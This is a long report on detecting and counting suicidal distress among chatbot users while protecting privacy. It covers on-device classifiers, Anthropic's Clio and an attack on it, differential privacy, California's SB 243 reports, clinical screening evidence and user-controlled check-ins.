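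The changes can still reveal private information. If a phone trained on a single sentence, its changes depend entirely on that sentence. In 2019 Zhu, Liu and Han showed that they could sometimes reconstruct the original text or picture from such changes. If phones send changes only after a crisis panel appears, the server can also infer who saw one just from which phones took part.

Engineers have two main defenses. With secure aggregation, phones scramble their changes so that the server can read only the total. With differential privacy, software limits how much any one person can affect the model and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare patterns like the private code for self-harm that Ash's classifier missed.

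The finished model can also leak information about its training data. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) concerns attacks that try to determine whether a particular text was used to train a classifier. For a suicide detector, a correct guess could reveal that a known person had written about wanting to die. Putting the model on phones makes these attacks easier, since anyone can take a copy and test it as often as they like.

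### When the company already has the conversation

The main limit of on-device detection is that most chatbots run in the cloud, so the operator receives the text anyway. If a man tells ChatGPT that he wants to die, OpenAI receives his message even if a classifier runs on his phone. The classifier would only mean that OpenAI doesn't also need to flag the message.

That still has some benefit, but OpenAI could create the flag later from the saved chat. OpenAI would also be replacing a large model that can read the whole conversation with a small one that may not be able to. For a cloud chatbot, a server-side classifier that deletes its flags would probably serve users better.

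When a chatbot runs on the phone to keep conversations private, any safety check has to run there too. *MindGap* (2026) describes a design for a chatbot for people with post-traumatic stress that keeps both the model and the session records on the device. Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI*, built a phone app in which three small models agree on a possible diagnosis, such as depression, without sending any data off the phone. They had soldiers in mind, who may avoid treatment if they think a commanding officer could see their records. Sending text from apps like these to a server for a safety check would destroy the privacy that brought people to them.

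Sealed server hardware offers a middle option between processing requests on the phone and sending them to the ordinary cloud. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. WhatsApp's Private Processing does the same for optional features such as summaries of unread messages. In both systems, the phone first verifies which software the server is running, then encrypts the request so that only approved software can open it. The server is meant to erase the request after answering, and the company's staff should be unable to read it.

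A distress detector could run inside such a server, next to the chatbot, and return its result only to the user. It could be far larger than one that fits on a phone. But the seal only protects people from the company's staff, so if the approved software included an instruction to alert the police, it would still carry it out. Apple publishes its server software so that researchers can look for such instructions.

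The hardware can also fail. In 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD server chips with equipment costing less than $1,000, although they needed physical access to the machines.

### A crisis with nothing sent

Suppose a woman is using a chatbot that runs entirely on her phone. On a train with no signal, she types, "I've said goodbye to everyone and they didn't notice. I won't be here on Monday."

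The app passes her last few messages to a classifier on the phone, which scores them 0.91, above the threshold of 0.6. The app then shows a panel with the 988 helpline number beside the chatbot's reply, using the phone's region setting to choose the number from a list that came with the app. It deletes the score and keeps only the time at which the panel may next appear, which it stores on the phone. Nobody learns anything if she closes the panel, but if she calls once she has a signal, the helpline and her phone company learn about the call.

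Ordinary app features could easily reveal what this design hides. Many apps send the developer a list of the screens people see, which could include an entry reading "crisis panel shown". A crash report might include her last message, and an automatic backup could copy the whole chat to the cloud. If the helpline list loaded from a website, the site's owner would see her internet address when she needed help. Even without these leaks, her partner can read everything if he knows her passcode.

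The design also leaves her alone with the decision, and if she puts the phone down, nobody will come to help. She could arrange in advance for the phone to text her sister directly, which would give her something like Trusted Contact without a company in the middle. But no reviewer would check the alert first, and a classifier as weak as Menta might raise so many false alarms that her sister would soon stop believing the texts.

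### Who could check it

Outsiders could test the promise that nothing leaves the phone by watching its network traffic while typing invented crisis messages, and by looking through the app's code. Apple relied on this kind of inspection in 2021, pointing out that every user would get the same software. Abelson and colleagues doubted that outsiders could see enough, because phone operating systems are opaque. Still, people outside Apple extracted its hashing software from iOS 14 in about two weeks. Within two days of the software's publication, others had made pairs of different images with the same hash.

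Outside researchers could also test the accuracy of a classifier that runs on their own phones. A university team could run 10,000 test messages in several languages through it and publish the results without asking the developer's permission. Nobody outside Anthropic can properly test the classifier behind Claude's banner.

Mistakes with real users would be much harder to find. The woman on the train would notice a panel that appeared for no reason, and the app could give her a button to report it and let her choose whether to include the message. But if the classifier missed her distress, she would see nothing to report. The app built by Bandara and colleagues sends out no logs, so its developers would learn of a miss only if a user or a bereaved family told them.

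The Ash study found its 80 misses because clinicians could read conversations that the classifier had not flagged. A phone-based service would need volunteers to donate whole conversations, including ones in which no panel appeared, and it should ask them when they are calm rather than in crisis. Even then, the people who most wanted to keep their distress private would be the least likely to volunteer, so the misses in their conversations might never be found.

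## Counting distress without identifying anyone: OpenAI, Clio and California's annual reports

If an app shows a crisis panel on someone's phone and then deletes the score, its developer never learns how often the panel appears. An aggregate statistic, such as "1,500 users saw the panel last week", would provide that information without naming anyone. Helplines could use these figures to plan staffing, and operators could use them to check whether a new model treats suicidal users better or worse than the old one. The figures also provide the base rate needed to judge a detector's flags.

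### How many ChatGPT users are in crisis?

The best-known figures come from OpenAI, which published estimates for a typical week in October 2025. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
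| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The share of users in the suicide row covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show several kinds of distress.

News reports spread the head counts widely. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gave both the 1.2 million and the 560,000. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* added that OpenAI admitted ChatGPT fails to direct people to helplines 9% of the time. That seems to be a misreading of GPT-5's 91% score on a test of deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI said that such error rates do not represent ordinary use.

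OpenAI also warned that small differences in measurement can change its estimates a great deal, because these conversations are so rare. Verily's filter shows why. At a base rate of 0.15%, it would flag about 1.14% of users. An analyst who knows the filter's error rates can correct for this. If the false alarm rate is the share of non-cases that the filter flags, then:

True rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

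With a false alarm rate of 1.0%, the formula gives the right answer, 0.15%. But if the analyst wrongly assumes a rate of 0.9%, the estimate from the same flags rises to 0.26%, and if they assume 1.1%, it falls to 0.04%. Among 800 million users, those two estimates correspond to 2.1 million and 340,000 people. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates with the estimates, so readers can't tell how far off the 1.2 million might be.

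OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer estimate for all users, although Chakarian says it released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. The company has said that later figures may not be comparable with the first ones. A drop from 0.15% to 0.10% could mean that users were doing better or that OpenAI had changed its classifier. OpenAI could show which by running the old and new methods on the same sample and publishing both results.

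A weekly figure also doesn't show whether the same people are in crisis every week. A count of 1.2 million people a week could mean anything from 1.2 million people a year, if they are the same people each week, to about 62 million, if they are always different. To find out, an operator has to follow individual users over time, which requires keeping much more sensitive data.

### Following users without reading their chats

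OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed individual users in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations, and no person read the chats. Five broad classifiers looked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence and problems with self-esteem. If one found something, narrower classifiers checked for specific signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "sweetie".

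For most of these signs, most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode showed them in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would have hidden this small group, who may most need help.

The researchers found the group by attaching the labels to internal user IDs and tracking how each person's conversations changed from day to day. They kept only the labels for the study, not the text. The published charts identify nobody, but the data behind them came close to a list of vulnerable people, because a table of labels by user and date shows how often a particular person seemed lonely in a particular week.

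Phang and colleagues do not describe any attempt to contact or restrict anyone based on the labels, so this was not a monitoring apparatus. An operator repeating the study could reduce the risk by replacing the IDs with random codes and destroying the key after matching the conversations. It could also ask users for permission first, as the researchers did in a separate trial with 981 participants.

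### How Clio groups conversations

A classifier counts only what its designers thought to look for. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns that nobody had listed in advance. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works. Suppose a user writes, "I'm the only vet in Harlow Creek, and since my brother's funeral I can't face going in."

1. **Summary.** A small AI model says what the user wants, leaving out private details: "The user wants help returning to work after a bereavement."
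2. **Clustering.** Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. **Minimum size.** Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Description.** A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title, such as "Cope with grief at work".
5. **Privacy check.** A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

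Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained after Clio processed a sample of 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the original chats contained details that could identify a person or a small group, and this fell to about 1.5% after the first step. By the fourth step, no description was specific enough to narrow the possibilities even to a few thousand people. A model graded the results, but it had scored 98% on a separate test with known answers.

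The whole process costs less than $50 per 100,000 conversations, so an operator could afford to run it often.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a 2026 pilot in which three research groups each analyzed about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. A group at Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude, which is close to measuring distress.

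The tool isn't good at that kind of measurement. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the descriptions tend to make problems sound worse than they are, and that researchers shouldn't use them to estimate how common a harm is. A model asked "What is upsetting this user?" may report distress even when the user only requested a pasta recipe. Anthropic had tested how accurately the tool identifies conversation topics, but not how accurately it identifies users' emotional states. It also withheld the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading results.

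Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories for counting. Clio is better at showing what is inside a category, such as whether grieving users mostly want help with a eulogy, insomnia or going back to work.

Clio's privacy protections also depend on what it is used for. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says Clio never analyzes a specific individual's behavior. That can be true only of its research use. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues' examples involve spam, sexual content and the resale of access to Claude, not suicide, but the same settings could let staff identify the accounts in a group of suicidal users.

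### Can someone work back to a person?

Before publishing the data from its pilot, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. They identified no one, and the closest they came was linking one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a stronger attacker, who can add their own conversations to the data and already knows a few facts about the target. They built a local copy of Clio and used invented medical chats. The attacker could confidently extract the target's disease in up to 65% of cases, depending on which AI models the copy used. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the success rate was 26% when the data contained 1,000 chats, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Clio's privacy check missed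 all 163 descriptions that revealed a disease.

Anthropic had considered planted conversations and judged them a very impractical way to attack a real study, because the attacker wouldn't know the dates or the questions in advance and most of the planted chats wouldn't be in the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might know the dates and questions. Anthropic is probably right that the risk to any one user is small at present. But its argument depends on how much effort an attacker would make, and someone trying to prove in a custody case that a former partner was suicidal might try very hard.

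Even a simple table can reveal information that was deliberately left out. Anthropic gives the example of a report on 100 conversations that lists 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as medium. The report omits the last category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a privacy harm unless it exposes someone. It could easily expose someone if the categories were levels of suicide risk among users at one small company.

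### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy is a way to limit such leaks mathematically, whatever else an attacker knows. It requires that any published result be almost as likely without a given person's data as with it:

Probability of a result with the person's data ≤ *e*^ε × probability of the same result without it

The same must hold the other way round. The number *e* is about 2.72, and a smaller ε (epsilon) gives people stronger protection.

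Software can achieve this for a count by adding Laplace noise, a random positive or negative number that is usually close to zero. The average size of the noise is the most one person can change the count, divided by ε.

Suppose 1,500 users saw a crisis panel last week. The operator counts each user at most once, however many panels they saw, so one person can change the total by at most one. With ε set to 1, the average size of the noise is also one. The noise has an 86% chance of changing the count by less than two, and a 99% chance of changing it by less than five. The operator might publish 1,501, which is as useful to a helpline as the exact number.

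A man who knows whether every other user saw the panel could work out from the exact total whether his colleague Dana did. The noisy total can change his estimate of the odds that she saw it by a factor of at most 2.72. If he first thought the chance was 50%, it could rise to at most 73%, and a chance of 0.15% could rise to about 0.4%. This is the worst case, since nobody really knows about all the other users.

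Small groups are harder to protect because the noise stays the same size while the count shrinks. Repeated publication makes this worse, because someone who sees the panel every week appears in 52 counts a year, and each one reveals a little more. With the simplest method, the operator has to make the noise in each count 52 times as large to keep the total ε for the year at 1.

| True count | Average error, one count | Average error, weekly counts for a year |
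|---|---|---|
| 1,200,000 | under 0.001% | 0.004% |
| 1,500 | 0.07% | 3.5% |
| 30 | 3% | 173% |
| 3 | 33% | 1,733% |

A town with three suicidal users might therefore get a published count of 55 one week and minus 49 the next. Leaving out small groups, as Clio does, avoids absurd counts but removes those groups from the statistics. If 0.15% of 250,000 conversations concerned suicide, and 1% of those 375 were in Georgian, there would be about four Georgian conversations, which almost any minimum group size would exclude. People whose language a detector handles badly could then be missing from the statistics as well. An operator could publish one figure a year for small groups instead of 52 weekly ones, but that still wouldn't help a group of three.

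Privacy is a poor reason to withhold a large total. In the earlier example, the noise needed to protect each user would change the estimate by one or two people, while an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false alarm rate changed it by more than 800,000.

Written summaries are much harder to protect than counts, which is the reason Tamkin and colleagues gave for not using differential privacy in Clio. *Urania* (2025) presents a system that does use it. *SHIP* (2026) explains that this system adds noise to the size of each group and to the counts used to choose the group's main keywords. According to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google has applied the method to real users in a study of what people ask its image generator to make.

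Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of this system. With Claude models and ε at 25, 48% of the diseases the attacker extracted were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. That is a real improvement, but an ε of 25 is a very weak guarantee, since *e*^25 is about 72 billion. The noise can also add a disease to the description of a group where nobody mentioned it. In a study of distress, it might add "suicide" to the description of a group of people who were worried about exams. The system protects single conversations rather than people, so someone who discusses suicide in 40 chats gets less protection than someone who does so once.

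### What California will count

California uses a much simpler statistic, the number of crisis referral notices each operator issued in the previous calendar year. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of Senate Bill 243, requires operators to report this number to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 1, 2027, so the first reports should cover 2026. Operators must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal ideation, and how they stop the chatbot from producing responses about it. The office will post the data online.

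The reports must not contain identifiers or other personal information about users. An operator could produce its figure with a counter that goes up by one whenever a notice appears, without recording who saw it.

The law also requires operators to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not define the phrase. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson says this leaves companies guessing what regulators will accept. Hanson knows of no accurate, widely validated way to predict outside a clinic whether someone will attempt suicide. Chatbots also tend to miss passive ideation. In one test, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, without any thought of how or when, and the chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Such misses would make the reported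 totals too low.

The law, however, requires operators to measure suicidal ideation, not to predict attempts. A sensible reading is that operators must test their detectors against clinicians' judgments, as the Ash study did, and count passive suicidal thoughts as well as explicit plans. Whether California would accept this reading is still unclear.

Hanson also sees a conflict with privacy law. To detect risk, an operator has to infer something about a user's mental health, and states such as Washington restrict the use of inferred health data. Operators also need real conversations to train better detectors. The conflict is real for training and testing, though an operator can ask volunteers to share their chats. It is much weaker for the annual count, which doesn't require keeping any conversations.

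The law limits the report to the referral count and the protocols, which oddly leaves out the evidence-based measurements. An operator that knew its detector missed 40% of suicidal users couldn't include that figure in the report. It could publish the figure on its own website, but the law doesn't require that.

### What a referral count leaves out

Suppose two companies each have a million users, 1,500 of whom are suicidal. Company A's detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Company B's catches 40% and wrongly flags 0.1%. If each flagged person sees one notice, Company A reports about 11,400 notices and Company B about 1,600. Company A has offered help to more than twice as many suicidal users, but a newspaper might conclude from the reports that its chatbot is driving people to despair.

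The law also doesn't require companies to report how many people saw the notices. A total of 10,000 notices could mean that 10,000 people saw one each or that 500 people saw 20 each. A company that waits two hours before showing another banner, as Anthropic does, will report fewer notices than one that shows a banner after every worrying message.

The count also doesn't show what happened next. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine more than 100 referrals. If those had been notices under the California law, they would have added more than 100 to the company's total, but the total would not have shown that he died.

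More informative reports could require more intrusive records. The PAUSE Act, the failed bill that would have paused conversations after repeated signs of crisis, would have required operators to document every credible crisis expression they detected, how long each pause lasted and how they responded, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The annual reports to the state would have contained no personal information, but each company would have needed a detailed file of crises to write them.

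As a middle course, an operator could count how many different users saw a notice and how many tapped the helpline number, and add a little noise to the counts before reporting them. It could also estimate its detector's errors each year from a sample of conversations that users had agreed to share. California would have to amend its law before the official reports could include these figures.

### Who helps the person being counted?

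Annual statistics can't help someone during a crisis. If a man tells a chatbot in January 2027 that he has said his goodbyes, and it shows him a helpline number, that notice adds one to the total California will receive in 2028. Any help he gets at the time has to come from the notice or the chatbot's reply.

Statistics from past conversations can help later users. Anthropic used Clio to compare groups of conversations with the flags from its safety classifiers, and found that the classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. An operator could use the same method to find groups of conversations about self-harm that its distress detector rarely flagged, then improve the detector. OpenAI estimated from real traffic that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%.

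The other limit is that software has to read the conversations before it can count anything. Differential privacy hides each person from whoever sees the published total, but not from the operator that calculates it. Someone who objects to any machine looking for signs of suicide in their messages would object to a count for the same reason as to a crisis banner, and the count doesn't offer them help.

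Phones could at least keep the individual results from the operator. A classifier on each phone would decide whether its owner had expressed suicidal thoughts that week. The phone would then send the true yes-or-no answer 73% of the time and deliberately send the opposite 27% of the time, which also gives an ε of 1 for each weekly answer. No single answer would reveal much, but the operator knows how often the answers are false and can correct the total. With 800 million users, the corrected total would typically be off by about 27,000, or 2% of the 1.2 million. With one million users and 1,500 true cases, it would typically be off by nearly 1,000, so this method would suit ChatGPT far better than a small therapy app.

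## Asking users directly: suicide screening and opt-in check-ins

Doctors usually ask patients about their state of mind, while a classifier has to estimate it from words written for another purpose. A patient who is asked knows that somebody wants the answer and can decide how much to reveal. Hospitals and clinics have asked millions of people about suicide, so there is good evidence on how useful the answers are.

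### What a "yes" predicts

Many clinics routinely give patients the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression form. The ninth question asks how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death* (Simon et al., 2016) compared 1.2 million of these forms, from about 510,000 adult outpatients in four US health systems, with later records of suicide attempts and deaths. Over two years, about 3.5% of patients who answered "nearly every day" attempted suicide, compared with 0.5% of those who answered "not at all". The figures for suicide deaths were 0.19% and 0.04%.

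The extra risk faded slowly and was still clear after 18 months. But in the first week, only about one in 500 of the "nearly every day" group made an attempt. Simon and colleagues conclude that the question identifies people with a lasting vulnerability but can't show who is in danger that week. A chatbot that gets a worrying answer therefore has reason to ask again months later.

The short screening version of the Columbia scale covers each level of suicidal thinking in turn, then recent behavior. Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, studied 18,684 patients at Stockholm's psychiatric emergency department. The best cut-off, having thought about a method, identified 56.5% of the patients who died by suicide within a week and 41.4% of those who did within a year, with a specificity of about 76%. The one-week figure is uncertain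 because only 13 patients died by suicide in that time. *Suicidal ideation is insensitive to suicide risk after emergency department discharge* (2021) studied 92,643 emergency patients and found that the screener identified only two of the 11 who died by suicide within 30 days (18%).

*Columbia Screen Robustly Predicts Death by Suicide in Swedish ER's*, on Columbia University's website, presents the Stockholm results as a success. Patients above the cut-off had roughly two to four times the odds of dying by suicide, but nearly half the patients who died that week had scored below it.

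### Asking and then doing nothing

ED-SAFE, a study in eight US emergency departments, tested whether screening helps. *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) followed 1,376 adults who had attempted suicide or had active suicidal thoughts in the week before their visit. Each department went through three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Attempted suicide within a year |
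|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 497 | 23% |
| Staff ask every patient about suicide | 377 | 22% |
| The same questions, plus a safety plan and follow-up calls | 502 | 18% |

Asking alone made no difference to these patients. But the researchers had found them by reading medical records, so the comparison doesn't show what screening does for people whom staff would otherwise miss. *Emergency Department Intervention Reduces Adult Suicide Risk*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health, reports that screening everyone doubled the number of patients identified as at risk.

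In the third phase, trained advisors phoned patients up to seven times over the year, for 10 to 20 minutes per call. About 61% of patients took at least one call. The calls probably produced most of the benefit, because hospital staff often skipped the other parts of the intervention. Of the patients who took the first call, only 37% remembered getting a written safety plan. The phases ran one after another, without random assignment, and the fall in total attempts was of borderline statistical significance. The calls were also expensive, and *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* describes the program as hard to sustain without research support.

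A later randomized trial tested something closer to what a chatbot might do, and its results were less encouraging. Simon and colleagues, writing in JAMA in 2022, followed nearly 19,000 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9. Some got usual care, some were also offered regular contact with a care manager, mostly through online messages, and some were offered an online course in coping skills. Over 18 months, 3.1% of the usual care group harmed themselves, compared with 3.3% of those offered a care manager and 3.9% of those offered the course. Fewer than half of the people offered either program took part. An operator would need to test its own messages before claiming that they save lives.

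### Does asking put the idea in someone's head?

Ethics committees have long worried that asking people about suicide might induce suicidal thoughts. In *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) describe how this leaves researchers needing evidence of safety before they can run the studies that would provide it. The team reviewed 13 studies, and none found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among the people asked.

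Later reviews agree. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm from asking. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, found small reductions in suicidal thoughts after people answered questions or saw material about suicide. Polihronis and colleagues, in *What's the harm in asking?*, also found no harm, but said more good randomized trials were needed to settle the question.

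In one of the best trials, Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2005) gave some high school students a survey with questions about suicide and others the same survey without them. Those asked about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts afterwards. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* recounts that high-risk students were less distressed if they had been asked.

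Averages can hide a person who reacts badly to being asked. *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter replying to Dazzi and colleagues, argues that nobody can ever rule out harm to a particular participant. That is true, but nobody can rule out harm from never asking either.

### People who answer "no"

The main weakness of asking is that many people in danger say they are fine. In the 2016 PHQ-9 study, 39% of the suicide attempts and 36% of the suicides in the month after a questionnaire were by people who had answered "not at all" when asked about thoughts of death or self-harm. In an earlier study by the same team, summarized in NEJM Journal Watch, people who gave that answer made a quarter of the attempts. Teenagers seem even harder to identify. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, 68% of the adolescents who attempted suicide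 within a year had not reported such thoughts. Screening questions at a children's emergency department did little better. In *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk*, they had identified 181 of the 495 patients treated for a suicide attempt.

These figures are stronger evidence about denial than McHugh and colleagues' finding that about 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts, because some of those people may never have been asked directly.

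People who deny suicidal thoughts on a screening form and later attempt suicide aren't always lying. Richards and colleagues (2019) interviewed 26 people who had attempted suicide within 60 days of answering "not at all". Some said they had felt no wish to die on the day they filled in the form. Others had hidden their suicidal thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or losing control over what happened next. No wording of the question will get a truthful answer from patients who don't want anyone to stop them, a group McHugh describes in *Suicidal thoughts not a reliable warning of suicide* (Cambridge University Press).

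For everyone else, the wording matters a good deal. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* asked 1,570 people whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves. Of the 332 who said no, 46 then agreed that they had thought "I should kill myself" or "maybe I should kill myself". In *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, researchers examined 83 occasions when psychiatrists asked about suicide. The psychiatrists mostly phrased the question in a way that invited a no, such as "No thoughts of harming yourself?", and patients asked this way were more likely to say they weren't suicidal. A chatbot that opens with "You're safe tonight, right?" would make the same mistake.

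People's answers also depend on who they think is listening. In the study that Psychiatric News described, many people told an app about suicidal thoughts and then denied them to an interviewer within a day. Lucas and colleagues (2014) found something similar when an animated figure interviewed 239 people about their lives. Some believed a computer was running the figure, and others believed a person was. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid to disclose and showed more sadness. The interview wasn't about suicide, but the result suggests that a chatbot would lose much of its advantage if users thought their answers went to a reviewer.

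### The same question every day

Kleiman and colleagues (2017) questioned people at high risk of suicide several times a day on their phones and found that suicidal thoughts can rise and fall within hours. A single questionnaire at a clinic can therefore easily miss a bad night. Asking repeatedly catches more of these episodes, provided it doesn't make people worse or drive them away.

The evidence on whether repeated questions worsen suicidal thoughts is mostly reassuring. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, patients' suicidal thoughts did not get worse over 28 days of answering questions on their phones, though a few patients disliked the experience. But in interviews for *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, some high-risk participants said the questions had intensified their suicidal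 thoughts or even started them. The effect wore off within a few hours, and nobody reported that it led to planning or an attempt. The researchers had told participants to stop if it became too much, so any check-in should be just as easy to pause.

Keeping people involved is harder. Kivelä and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies of this kind and found that participants answered about 70% of the questions on average. But these were research volunteers, who were often paid and had staff to remind them. People drop out much faster in ordinary life. Baumel and colleagues (2019) looked at 93 mental health apps and found that only 3.3% of the median app's users still opened it after 30 days. Pratap and colleagues (2020) studied about 100,000 people in eight phone-based health studies and found that half dropped out within about five and a half days. Participants referred by a clinician stayed about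 40 days longer.

### Chatbots that ask

Chatbots have a mixed record of asking users about suicide. Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) tested 29 chatbot apps with messages based on the Columbia scale, starting with a wish to be dead and becoming steadily more dangerous. None of the apps met the researchers' standard for an adequate response, and nearly half failed to meet even a relaxed one. Many of the apps ran on models that are now well out of date, and today's leading models would surely do better.

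Trials often leave out the people who most need such questions. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues published a randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults. It substantially reduced symptoms of depression, and people used it for more than six hours on average. But the researchers excluded anyone who was actively suicidal, and staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns. Both precautions were sensible for a first trial, but they mean the results don't show how actively suicidal people would respond to a chatbot with nobody monitoring it.

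Nobody seems to have published a trial of scheduled safety check-ins in a general-purpose chatbot.

### A check-in the user controls

Such a feature could be simple. It would be off until the user turned it on, and the user would fill in the settings.

| Setting | Some possible choices |
|---|---|
| When to ask | Sundays at 8 p.m., or every evening for a month after leaving the hospital |
| What to ask | A standard question about suicidal thoughts, or one in the user's own words |
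| What to keep | Nothing, or the answers for 60 days, on the phone only |
| After a bad answer | Show a safety plan and a helpline, offer to draft a text to a friend, or just talk |
| After no answer | Do nothing, or send one reminder |

The app should tell nobody else unless the user has separately chosen a contact. It should also offer check-ins on sleep, drinking or exam stress through the same menu, so that a list of people who have turned on check-ins doesn't identify those worried about suicide.

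Suppose a man comes home from the hospital after a suicide attempt. He sets the check-in for Sunday evenings and writes his own question, "Is it back?", with answers from 0 to 3. If he answers 2 or 3, he wants to see his safety plan and be asked whether he would like help writing to his brother. The app itself shows the question and keeps the answers on his phone, so they don't become part of a conversation on the operator's servers.

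On the third Sunday he taps 2. The app asks whether he is thinking of killing himself, and he taps yes. It asks whether he has decided how, and he taps no. It then shows the helpline number and his plan, which begins with giving his spare pills to his brother, and he sends the text. All that week he had used the chatbot only for his tax return and had written nothing about how he felt, so no classifier could have found him.

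In May the man feels worse but taps 0 because he doesn't want to talk about it, and the app accepts the answer. In June he stops answering, and the app sends one reminder, as he had asked, and then nothing more. When he set up the check-in in March, he might have wanted more follow-up than that, and he could have chosen it.

A woman who hates the idea of a machine asking after her every week never turns the feature on. If she writes to the same chatbot one night that she can't see a reason to go on, she still gets its reply and perhaps a banner, but no check-in on Sunday.

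### How many people it would miss

The woman's case is probably far more common than the man's. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 1,500 of whom are suicidal in a given week. If 5% of those 1,500 have turned on check-ins, half of those 75 people are still answering, and 60% of those who answer do so truthfully, the check-ins find about 22 people. Even that may be an overestimate, given how quickly people abandon apps. Verily's filter would find 1,416 of the same 1,500.

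The filter would also wrongly flag nearly 10,000 people, while almost everybody who said in a check-in that they were suicidal would mean it. The 22 would also have said what help they wanted, which an operator can't learn from any classifier. Check-ins therefore work well for the people who choose them and barely affect anybody else's privacy, but they are a very poor way to find suicidal users in general.

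Operators could reach more people without pressing anyone by offering the feature at sign-up, when most people are calm. Better still, a nurse could help patients set it up before they leave the hospital. People referred by a clinician stay much longer, and patients in the North Carolina trial were far more likely to complete an advance directive with a helper than with a leaflet. If 30% of suicidal users enrolled, the same arithmetic would give 135 people, which would be an improvement but would still leave out more than nine in ten.

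### When a classifier prompts the question

An operator might try to close that gap by having a classifier decide whom to ask. If a user writes, "I can't do this anymore," and the chatbot asks whether she is thinking about suicide, that is ordinary conversation, because she raised the subject and a friend would ask too. It is different if software adds up small signs over several weeks and the chatbot asks about suicide while she is planning a holiday. She can refuse to answer, but the check-in isn't opt-in, because the operator has already drawn a conclusion about her without her agreement.

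A check-in is opt-in only if it would not appear when the user left every setting alone. A check-in prompted by signs of distress could meet that test if the user had chosen an extra option, "Also ask me when I sound bad." The user would then be agreeing both to the system inferring distress and to the question, and some users might well want that.

Asking without an opt-in can still be better than what operators do now. Verily's filter would flag about 11,400 people per million, of whom only about 12% would be suicidal. If the app asked them all a private question, and 60% of the suicidal users and 1% of the others said yes, that would identify about 950 people, 89% of them suicidal, without a reviewer reading anything. More than 550 suicidal users would say no, so the app should show the helpline number to everyone it asks, whatever they answer.

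Penalizing users for not answering would ruin an opt-in check-in. If an operator sends a conversation to a reviewer because the user closed the question, or saves a "no" next to the flag the question was meant to check, the user is no longer free to choose whether to answer, and people would soon learn to tap "I'm fine".

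## When health surveillance without consent is justified: New York's diabetes registry

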